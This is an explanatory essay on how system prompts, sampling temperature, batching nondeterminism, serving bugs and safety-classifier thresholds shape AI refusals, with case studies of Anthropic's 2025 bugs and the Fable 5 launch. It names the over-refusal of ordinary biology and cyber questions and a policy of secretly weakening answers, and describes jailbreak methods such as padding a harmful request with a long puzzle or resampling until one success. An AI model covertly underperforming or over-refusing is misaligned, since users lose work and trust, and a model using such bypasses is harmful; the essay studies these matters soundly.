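Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, argue against treating a system prompt as evidence that a system is safe, even though prompts are much easier to read than model weights. They say a prompt shows what the developer wants, but a model responds to statistical patterns from its training and may interpret "be truthful" quite differently from a human reader. The same instruction can also have different effects in two models from the same family. If regulators certified prompts, a company could publish well-written instructions that its model fails to follow, or use further training to steer the model another way. xAI blamed Grok's failure in July 2025 on innocuous-looking style instructions, which supports their argument.

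The published text may also be only a small part of what the model receives. Patsakis and colleagues compared Anthropic's official prompts for five Claude models with leaked versions. The official prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Most of the leaked text concerned tools, and only 9% of it was safety policy, compared with about a third of the official text. For four of the five models, at least three-quarters of the official wording also appeared in the leaked version, which suggests that the leaks were largely genuine. An outsider who followed only the official prompt would miss edits to the unpublished text.

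Neumann, Sargeant and Singh still see value in publishing prompts with their version history, because the history can show who changed an instruction, when and why. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) give two examples in *Who Controls the Conversation?*. Claude's published prompt first allowed some creative writing with sexual or violent themes, then within months prohibited graphic versions. xAI's public record shows that the company removed a line about politically incorrect claims on 9 July 2025 and added a similar one on 12 July. On 15 July, it told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI.

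The public record of xAI's prompt edits showed what had changed more precisely than any test of Grok's answers could have. Such a record helps people learn that something changed and decide what to test, provided that the public copy matches the one in use. However, it often omits the reasons for the changes. *Promptware Engineering* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of real software projects in which developers had documented only 21.9% of their prompt changes.

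### How temperature, top-p and top-k work

A model gives every possible next word a score. (Strictly, it scores tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The service then converts the scores into probabilities with a formula that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, set out:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + … + exp(zₙ / T)]

Here zᵢ is the score of word i, T is the temperature, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Dividing by the sum over all n words makes the probabilities add up to 1.

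Suppose someone asks a borderline question about mixing cleaning products, and the first word of the answer can only be "Sorry", "Sure" or "Well", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probability of "Sorry" is 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5%.

| First word | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
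| Sorry | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| Sure | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| Well | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

If "Sorry" begins a refusal, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 makes a refusal much less likely. For a question where "Sure" has the highest score, the same change makes an answer less likely. A higher temperature can therefore leave the overall refusal rate almost unchanged while making each decision less predictable. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the word with the highest score, which is called *greedy decoding*.

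*Top-p* removes unlikely words before the software picks one. It keeps words, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches p. With p at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, "Sorry" and "Sure" together reach 91.0%, so the software drops "Well" and rescales the other two to 73.1% and 26.9%. At a temperature of 2, the first two words reach only 81.3%, so all three stay. A provider that raises the temperature may therefore let in words that top-p used to exclude. *Top-k* instead keeps the k most probable words, so with k at 2, "Well" drops out at any temperature.

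Reasoning effort changes how much text the model writes before its answer, but not the sampling settings used to pick each word. More reasoning gives a model more opportunity to recognise a harmful request. OpenAI reported in January 2025 that many attacks on its o1 models succeeded less often when the models thought for longer, although some kinds of attack did not weaken. Later that year, *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* showed that attackers could exploit long reasoning by putting a lengthy harmless puzzle before a harmful request. A safety test at one effort level is therefore weak evidence of safety at another. Anthropic's published reasons for changing the default effort in Claude Code concerned speed and quality, not refusals.

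### Do sampling settings change refusals?

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Each model received every request 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. A seed is the number that starts the software's random choices, so reusing it should reproduce them. Another model then classified each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

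The judgement changed at least once across the 20 runs for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. When Larsen held the temperature at 1 and changed only the seed, it changed for 13% to 24%. Judgements varied most where the right answer is debatable. Almost 90% of the 112 requests about copyright were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed, while none of the 15 about self-harm were.

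The higher temperature did not make the models more compliant on average. Full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at a temperature of 1, although Larsen suspects that some of those answers were too incoherent to help anyone. But an attacker can send the same request many times and needs only one success. If a model complies 5% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

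Larsen's percentages probably overstate the instability. They include changes between refusing and partly complying, and the judge made mistakes. A second judge agreed with it on 89.1% of the answers both assessed. The models tested are also much smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots.

### Why the same request can get different answers at temperature zero

For 5% to 12% of Larsen's requests, the judgement changed between runs even at temperature zero, where seeds should not matter because the software always takes the top-scoring word. Error by the judge and rounding each explain part of this.

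Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds the result to 1.00, and the same happens when it adds another 0.004. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

Services process many users' requests together, in a *batch*, to use their chips efficiently. The chips that run language models split long sums into pieces, and the split can depend on how many requests the chip is processing, so a person's answer can change because other people are using the service more. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, using work by Thinking Machines Lab, that a chip can give identical results every time it processes the same batch, but a user's request lands in a different batch each time. Fixing the seed does not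 help, because the variation arises before any random choice. In a passage that Willison quotes, Thinking Machines Lab considers changing server load the main reason nearly all such services give inconsistent answers.

Chauvin and colleagues saw these fluctuations in a commercial service. They repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks in August 2025, and the probabilities it returned for the first word of the reply varied around an average.

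Such small differences matter only when two words are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, a model assigned a probability of 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have". In another, it assigned 46.64% to "know" and 46.65% to "have", so greedy decoding chose a different word. The rest of the answer continued from that word, and in a long chain of reasoning, one early difference can lead to a different conclusion.

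Researchers tested four models on 12 set-ups, combining two chip types, two chip counts and three batch sizes. For a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, or about three problems, since the contest has only 30. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. These runs used the 16-bit number format BF16. With the more precise 32-bit format, FP32, the variation on the contest disappeared.

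Engineers can remove most of this variation, but the model then runs somewhat more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode for the SGLang serving software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Differences between types of chip are harder to eliminate. Yuan and colleagues proposed storing weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32, which slows the model down. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a faster method that fixes the order of additions. On three types of chip, it gave bit-for-bit identical results for the model's linear layers, which are a large part of the calculation but not all.

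Batching seldom turns a refusal into an answer. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested three small models at temperature zero and found that changes in batching altered 0.51% of an automatic scorer's safety judgements. A reviewer read 63 of the changed answers and found a real change in behaviour in only 17, which reduced the estimate to about 0.16%. In many of the others, the model had only worded its refusal differently. Scoring errors therefore probably account for much of Larsen's 5% to 12%, although the two experiments used different models and counted different things.

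A wider test of 15 models found rates from zero to 2.39%, with 159 changes from complying to refusing and 81 from refusing to complying. Kadadekar also reran 55 of the changed cases from the first test. Of these changes, 22 recurred on ordinary serving software, and none recurred on software whose calculations don't depend on the batch. This is good evidence that batching caused those 22.

Providers sometimes reduce numerical precision on purpose, through quantization. Kadadekar reviews earlier studies which found that compression can change a model's safety behaviour in ways that tests of ordinary tasks do not reveal, and that attackers can exploit quantization. The main results date from 2024, so the effects may differ in size in current models. The results still give a provider good reason to rerun its refusal tests as well as its accuracy tests when it changes the number format.

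### Anthropic's serving bugs of 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that serve the company's models.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version with a one-million-token context window. On 29 August, a routine change to how it spread requests across servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. If a user's first request went to the wrong server, the next one would probably go there too, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

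The second bug began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave high probabilities to words that should almost never appear. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the setting on 2 September.

The third affected the choice of words. Claude's software chooses only among words within a top-p limit, typically 0.99 or 0.999. To find them quickly, it used an approximate version of top-k, which should have risked errors only among the least likely words. The model calculated probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler, the program that translates software into instructions for the chip, converted some of the steps to 32 bits. Different steps could then rank different words as most probable, and sometimes the software dropped the most probable word.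 In the example about cleaning products, this would remove "Sorry" and leave a choice between "Sure" and "Well".

Anthropic had added a workaround for a related fault in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a deeper bug in the approximate top-k, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. On 9 September, Anthropic announced on its customer incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had resolved this bug in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later it added that Opus 3 was affected too.

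Compilers still produce errors of this kind. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026) describes faults in the same compiler, including one that returned the wrong positions for the largest values in a narrow table without warning.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change, because the company had no clear way to match complaints to recent infrastructure changes. A single log covering both prompts and servers would have made it easier to notice that the two happened on the same day.

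Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the servers that customers use. That should catch routing errors, which a test on a separate machine would miss. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who objected that Anthropic seemed to lack unit tests, which check one small piece of software at a time. He had a point about the third bug, because comparing the approximate top-k with an exact one over many batch sizes could have exposed the missing words directly, whereas a general evaluation would show only a slightly lower score.

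Anthropic then switched to exact top-k and ran more of the calculation in 32-bit precision, accepting a small loss of speed. The repair slightly changed which words fell inside the top-p limit, so the company told customers who set their own top-p value that they might need to readjust it.

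## What happens when a safety classifier's threshold is moved?

When a chatbot provider moves a safety classifier's threshold, it trades false alarms against missed dangers, much as a hospital does when it adjusts a patient monitor's alarm. The hospital usually finds out about a missed emergency because the patient gets worse, but the provider seldom learns that it answered a request it should have blocked.

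### Two kinds of error

A classifier produces a *false positive*, or false alarm, when it flags a harmless request, and a *false negative*, or miss, when it lets a harmful one through. Three measures describe its performance:

- The **true positive rate** is the share of harmful requests that it flags. Recall and sensitivity are other names for it.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless requests that it flags.
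- **Precision** is the share of flagged requests that really are harmful.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier gives each request a risk score from 0 to 1. With the threshold at 0.3, it flags 99% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. The company then raises the threshold to 0.5, and the rates fall to 95% and 0.5%.

| | Threshold 0.3 (stricter) | Threshold 0.5 (looser) |
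|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 99 | 95 |
| Harmful requests missed | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless requests flagged | About 500,000 | About 50,000 |
| Precision | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,050 | 0.19%, or 1 in 530 |

Only one request in 100,000 is harmful, so although the classifier is good, its precision is very low at both settings, and almost everyone it blocks has done nothing wrong.

Raising the threshold avoids false alarms on 450,000 harmless requests a day and lets through four additional harmful ones, so there are 112,500 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. The company should keep the lower threshold if a miss does, on average, more than 112,500 times as much damage as a false alarm. The damage from missing a request for an insulting joke is clearly below that level, but the average damage from missing a request for help with a biological weapon could well be above it, even though most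 people who asked for such help would never manage to build one.

The balance also depends on what happens after the classifier flags a request. If the user gets an answer from a slightly weaker model instead of a refusal, a false alarm does less harm, and the company can justify a stricter threshold. Anthropic made this point when it launched Claude Fable 5. The argument is weaker for developers who use the API, because the service blocks a flagged request unless the developer has set up a fallback, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.

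### Why misses go unnoticed

If one wrongly blocked user in a thousand complains, the company in the example receives 500 complaints a day at the stricter threshold and 50 at the looser one. Its staff can see the improvement almost immediately. The four extra misses produce no complaints, because people who wanted harmful help and got it have no reason to report it.

Reading ordinary traffic would not help much either. At the looser threshold, the 9.95 million unflagged requests include five harmful ones, so a reviewer picking at random would have to read about 2 million, on average, to find one. The company therefore has to measure the classifier's true positive rate with test requests it already knows to be harmful. The measured rate may still be too optimistic, since a real attacker can reword a blocked request and try again.

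A safety classifier's misses can stay hidden for months. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the case, using the company's own Risk Report. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. An internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so the true positive rate on these platforms was zero for eleven months and there was no record to check. If the setting had blocked every chemistry question instead, the contractors would probably have complained the same day.

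Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap probably did little harm, but Anthropic could check this only because it still had the raw transcripts.

### Threshold, training and policy text

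Users who suddenly see fewer false alarms cannot tell whether the company moved the threshold, retrained the classifier or rewrote the rules it applies. These three changes affect safety differently.

| Change | What the company edits | Effect on errors | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the threshold | One number | Fewer false alarms usually mean more misses, and the reverse | At once |
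| Retraining the classifier | The classifier's weights | Both kinds can fall, or both can rise | After training and testing |
| Rewriting the policy text | The rules on what counts as harmful | Some correct blocks become false alarms, or the reverse | After retraining, or at once if the classifier reads the text |

Companies seldom announce a threshold change by itself. In September 2024, Google announced a similar change alongside two updated Gemini 1.5 models, whose adjustable API safety filters were off by default. Developers could still turn the filters on and choose how likely harm had to be before a filter blocked something. These filters act on the probability that content is harmful rather than the severity of the harm, so they can allow a request with a small chance of being extremely dangerous but block an almost certain insult.

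Anthropic's research gives the best evidence of what retraining and redesign can do. The company writes a "constitution" for its classifiers, a set of plain-language rules about what to allow. The rules might permit help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making banned chemicals. A language model turns the rules into example conversations, and the classifier learns from those. The first version cut the success rate of *jailbreaks*, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%, but it also increased refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured an increase of 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. That is only about 19 conversations, so the figure is rough.

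The next version added a first check that uses little compute. A probe reads the model's internal activity on every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together. The probe can raise many false alarms without annoying anyone because a flag triggers a second check, not a refusal.

In the example, suppose the strict threshold of 0.3 now only selects requests for a second classifier, which clears 99% of the harmless ones and still flags 97 of the 99 harmful ones. The company then has about 5,000 false alarms and 3 misses, fewer of each than with the looser threshold. Real results are consistent with this. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside and internal testers made 198,000 attempts to defeat it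 and found one serious weakness. Anthropic calls the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% an 87% improvement, although the two figures come from different models and different samples of traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) makes a more even comparison by measuring four designs by their refusals in the first week after deployment. It describes the final system's refusal rate as acceptable.

Rewriting the policy text changes what counts as an error. After Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026, Anthropic published four categories of cybersecurity request: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work such as writing exploits, low-risk work such as scanning public systems, and benign work such as debugging. At that time, searching for software flaws that other models could not easily find counted as high-risk, and the classifiers were meant to block it. By September the policy had changed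 to let everyone search source code for flaws with Fable 5.1, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model explains, but it still blocked such searches in compiled programs, where attackers more often work. A block on a source-code search that was correct in July could therefore be a false alarm in September.

It is harder to compare an old classifier with a new one when the rules have also changed. If a company scores both against the new rules, the old classifier looks worse partly because it was enforcing different rules.

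Some classifiers take the policy text as input with every request instead of learning it in training. OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. A company that uses one can change its rules by editing a document, which is as quick as moving a threshold. The effect is harder to predict than that of a threshold change, for the same reasons that the effect of a system-prompt edit is.

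### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers strictly when it released the model on 9 June 2026. It reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes sessions in which the classifiers were right, so it is not a false positive rate. It is also a rate per session. If every session contained 20 requests and flags occurred independently, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests.

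The average also hid large differences between subjects. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8. The company had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it no longer trusted that approach because its models had become better at real laboratory problems and it was worried about well-funded attackers. It chose to release Fable 5 early with broad classifiers and narrow them later, rather than hold the model back until they were more precise.

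Users noticed at once. In *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026), a security researcher complained that the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Goldman reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic may have adjusted something in between, but we can't tell what from one repeated question.

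An anonymous tester sent 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark to Fable 5. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports that the classifiers blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifiers blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of 15 on virology. They blocked none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and none of the 15 on computer security. With only 15 questions per subject, the gap between school biology and virology could be due to chance. The result is compatible with Anthropic's 5%, since most sessions have nothing to do with biology, but it suggests that the biology classifier responded much more to a question's subject than to its danger.

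### The dispute over invisible safeguards

Fable 5 originally gave deliberately weaker answers to requests about developing frontier AI, without telling the user. The original system card, quoted by Willison, listed possible methods: altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or using a version of the model with a little extra training. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. On a service with 10 million daily requests, that would be 3,000 requests a day.

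When Anthropic abandoned the policy, it explained the reasoning behind it in a statement that Willison reproduced. It said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. The company could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. By this account, Anthropic kept the safeguard secret partly to avoid affecting harmless users.

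The argument has some force, because a user who sees every block can learn where the boundary lies. But it doesn't account for the harm done by hidden false alarms. As mkotlikov points out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, a user can work around a mistaken refusal but cannot tell when an answer has been secretly weakened. Mistakes were also likely, since code for training a small model resembles code for training a very large one. A programmer given a bad answer might spend days looking for the fault in their own work.

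Secrecy also prevents the complaints that normally reveal false alarms. Under the original design, false alarms would have been as hard to notice as misses, and nobody outside Anthropic could have checked its claim that there were few. Researchers who tested Fable 5 on AI development tasks might unknowingly have published scores for a weakened model. The large AI companies that Anthropic most wanted to slow down were probably best able to detect the limits, because they could run the same task on several models and compare the results.

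The policy drew fierce criticism, some of it from people who usually support Anthropic's safety work. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, called it "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

Anthropic backed down on 10 June, one day after the launch. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that developers using the API would be told why. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The next day it revised the system card and recorded this in a changelog at the front.

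Making the safeguard visible did not settle whether it should exist. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research while everyone else kept access (Fortune, 2026). No choice of threshold could have satisfied either of them, because both objected to the policy itself.

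### The stricter cyber classifier of 30 June

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered export controls on it. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone.

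According to Anthropic, the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work, and several weaker models could produce the same results. Still, this one reported bypass led to the model being off the market for almost three weeks, while a much larger number of false alarms had led only to complaints. Misses usually go unnoticed, but one that researchers find and report can have severe consequences for the company. A provider that has been through this has a strong reason to accept more false alarms.

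To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the reported technique, announced it on 30 June and restored access the next day. The published block rate of over 99% is a true positive rate for that one technique, not for harmful cybersecurity requests in general. Anthropic gave no number for the extra false alarms in coding and debugging, so a software company deciding whether to rely on Fable 5 knew that they would increase but not by how much.

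In the same announcement, Anthropic explained how its safety margin limits the damage from bypasses. Many bypasses are narrow, meaning they get the classifier to accept slightly more than it should. If the classifier also blocks requests that are well short of harmful, a narrow bypass lets through only requests that would do little damage. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

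The margin gives less protection against a bypass that works on a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic reported that nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June, but it thinks complete resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible. The margin is certain to inconvenience people with ordinary questions every day.

### The biology update of 7 August

Five weeks later, Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks to another model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now handle most requests to interpret lab results, discuss symptoms or help students with biology.

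The update combined a change of policy text with retraining, and Anthropic also said the classifier's boundary had moved to let more requests through. It published no miss rate, but reported checking that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, meaning work with both beneficial and dangerous applications. "Generally" could mean 99% or 90%. In the example with 10 million requests, raising the threshold alone cut flags by 90% and multiplied misses by five. Users could therefore see an 85% fall in fallbacks after a real improvement in the classifier or after a looser threshold alone.

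Anthropic's description of the work is some evidence that the classifier improved, because a company that only wanted fewer complaints would not need new rules, new data or outside experts. But the description cannot show how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, or whether that number rose.

The figure also leaves out blocks that Anthropic considers correct. Fable 5 still handed over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic defends this by noting that harmful and beneficial work can look very similar. Scientists developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. A vaccine researcher whose request falls back experiences a false alarm, even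 though the block is correct under the policy.

The fallback model for flagged biology questions had also changed, from Opus 4.8 in June to the newer Opus 5 by August. A false alarm in August was probably less of a problem for the user than one in June, even before the number of false alarms fell.

A developer might withhold a miss rate because it could tell attackers where to concentrate. Anthropic did not apply this reasoning consistently, because on 1 September it published results for both kinds of error in Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers. The classifiers got a perfect score on a test of harmful requests. They also blocked significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5's classifiers, though more than Opus 5's. A perfect score cannot show whether a classifier would do worse on harder requests, so Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could make up to 400 calls per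 task and learn from each block. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5 did. Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biology safeguards.

False alarms are harder for outsiders to count in Anthropic's later products. For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the company is refining its safeguards partly by using "account trust signals", according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, so two customers who send the same request may get different results. Customers may also pay for false alarms, because Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before the model writes anything. Anthropic says it does this because these categories had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, but the page does not give the rates.

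## How much testing shows that a change did no harm?

Anthropic said that Fable 5's relaxed biology classifier would still "generally" catch harmful requests. To give a number instead, a company has to decide how large a drop in detection would matter and then run enough tests to rule out a drop that large.

### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

Suppose a coding assistant's provider wants to shorten its system prompt. Engineers run 100 tasks with each prompt, and the assistant completes 80 with the old one and 75 with the new one. The difference is not statistically significant, because two equally good prompts would often differ by five tasks through luck. But the 95% confidence interval for the change in completion rate runs from a loss of about 17 percentage points to a gain of about 7, so the new prompt could be much worse.

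In an ordinary significance test, the engineers assume that the change did nothing unless they find strong evidence otherwise. A small test seldom provides such evidence, so the less they test, the more easily a bad change gets through. A *non-inferiority test* reverses the assumption. Before testing, the engineers choose a *margin*, the largest loss they will accept, such as 3 points. They assume that the new version is worse by at least that much, and approve it only if results this good would then have at most a 5% chance of occurring. In practice, they check that the one-sided 95% confidence limit for the loss is smaller than the margin. The limit in the example is about 15 points, so the new prompt fails, and the engineers must either test more or keep the old one.

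Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, calculate how often each of the two rules would release a harmful update. In their example, the update lowers a score by 0.20, the margin is 0.05 and the measurement has a standard error of 0.10. A company that releases anything not proven harmful would release this update 56% of the time. With a non-inferiority test, it would do so less than 0.1% of the time.

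A version that passes can still be worse. If the old version scored 80% and the new one 79%, on 20,000 tasks each, the new version would be statistically significantly worse and would still pass with a 3-point margin. Choosing the margin therefore means deciding how much harm to accept, and a margin that suits coding tasks may be far too wide for questions about drug doses.

A change can also pass a non-inferiority test because the test is too insensitive to detect harm. *Assay sensitivity* is a trial's ability to distinguish a treatment that works from one that does not. *Through the looking glass*, an explainer on non-inferiority in medicine, points out that a trial without it will probably fail to show that a new drug is better, but may well show that the drug is "non-inferior", because the trial cannot detect differences between treatments. Similarly, a new version of a coding assistant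 will pass if the tasks are so easy that both it and the old version complete them all.

### How many tasks a test needs

The number of tasks for each version is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the old and new versions, and d is the difference between them. The value of z₁ depends on how often the engineers will tolerate a false alarm when nothing has changed, and is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% level. The value of z₂ depends on the test's *power*, the chance that it detects a real fall of size d, and is 0.842 for 80% power.

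For a fall from 80% to 77%, the formula gives 2.487² × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.03², or about 2,300 tasks per version. A non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin needs about 2,200 per version to give a new version exactly as good as the old one an 80% chance of passing.

The engineers need far fewer tasks if they run both versions on the same ones. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, tasks that both versions get right, or both get wrong, don't show which is better. The share of tasks on which the versions disagree can therefore replace the bracket in the formula. If that share is one in ten, the engineers need 6.18 × 0.1 / 0.0009, or about 700 tasks. The versions would disagree on about 70 of them, and a 3-point fall would mean that the old version alone succeeded on about 45 and the new one alone on about 25.

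*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared the two methods on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. Pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. The saving is larger in the coding example, where the versions share a model and differ only in their prompt.

The required number of tasks rises quickly as the margin shrinks. A 1-point margin takes nine times as many tasks as a 3-point margin, or about 6,200 if the versions still disagree on one task in ten. If the edit is so slight that they disagree on only one in fifty, about 1,200 tasks are enough for the 1-point margin.

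These figures assume that the tasks are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong, so the true standard error was about three times what the usual formula gave. The test was as informative as about 1,000 independent questions. Kotawala found a similar problem on a leaderboard whose benchmark has 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably, and the number rose to six when he allowed for similarities among questions on the same subject.

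The model's answers also vary by chance, and engineers can reduce this noise by asking each question several times. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. He advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because this changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

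### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures matter even if they happen once in 10,000 requests, and a test may not reveal any. If n independent trials produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It holds because a failure with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of not occurring in n trials, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

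A chatbot that gives no dangerous answers to 3,000 medical test questions could therefore still give one in every 1,000. At a million such questions a day, it would give 1,000 dangerous answers daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take 3 million test questions with no dangerous answers. By the same rule, a classifier's perfect score means little without the number of test requests. With 300 requests, the true miss rate could be as high as 1%.

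*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see a "no events" result to consider how thoroughly the researchers looked for events, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If an automatic grader misses half the dangerous answers, the upper limit on their true rate doubles. The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but attackers' requests seldom resemble test cases, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in service.

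Comparing two low failure rates takes even more trials. To detect a rise from one failure in 1,000 to two, with the same 80% power and 5% significance level, engineers would need about 18,500 trials of each version.

### Checking many measures at once

A provider usually wants to know how a change affects coding, refusals, languages and much else. If engineers test for significant harm on ten independent measures, each at the 5% level, they have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when performance has not changed. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence on each measure, but this makes real harm easier to miss.

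Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that harmed one group of users slightly more than the margin allowed and helped all the others, with 512 test examples per group. A rule that releases any update not proven harmful let this one through 92.7% of the time with a single group, and 99.7% of the time with 32 groups and the usual correction for multiple comparisons. A rule that required every group to pass a non-inferiority test released it in 2.6% of trials.

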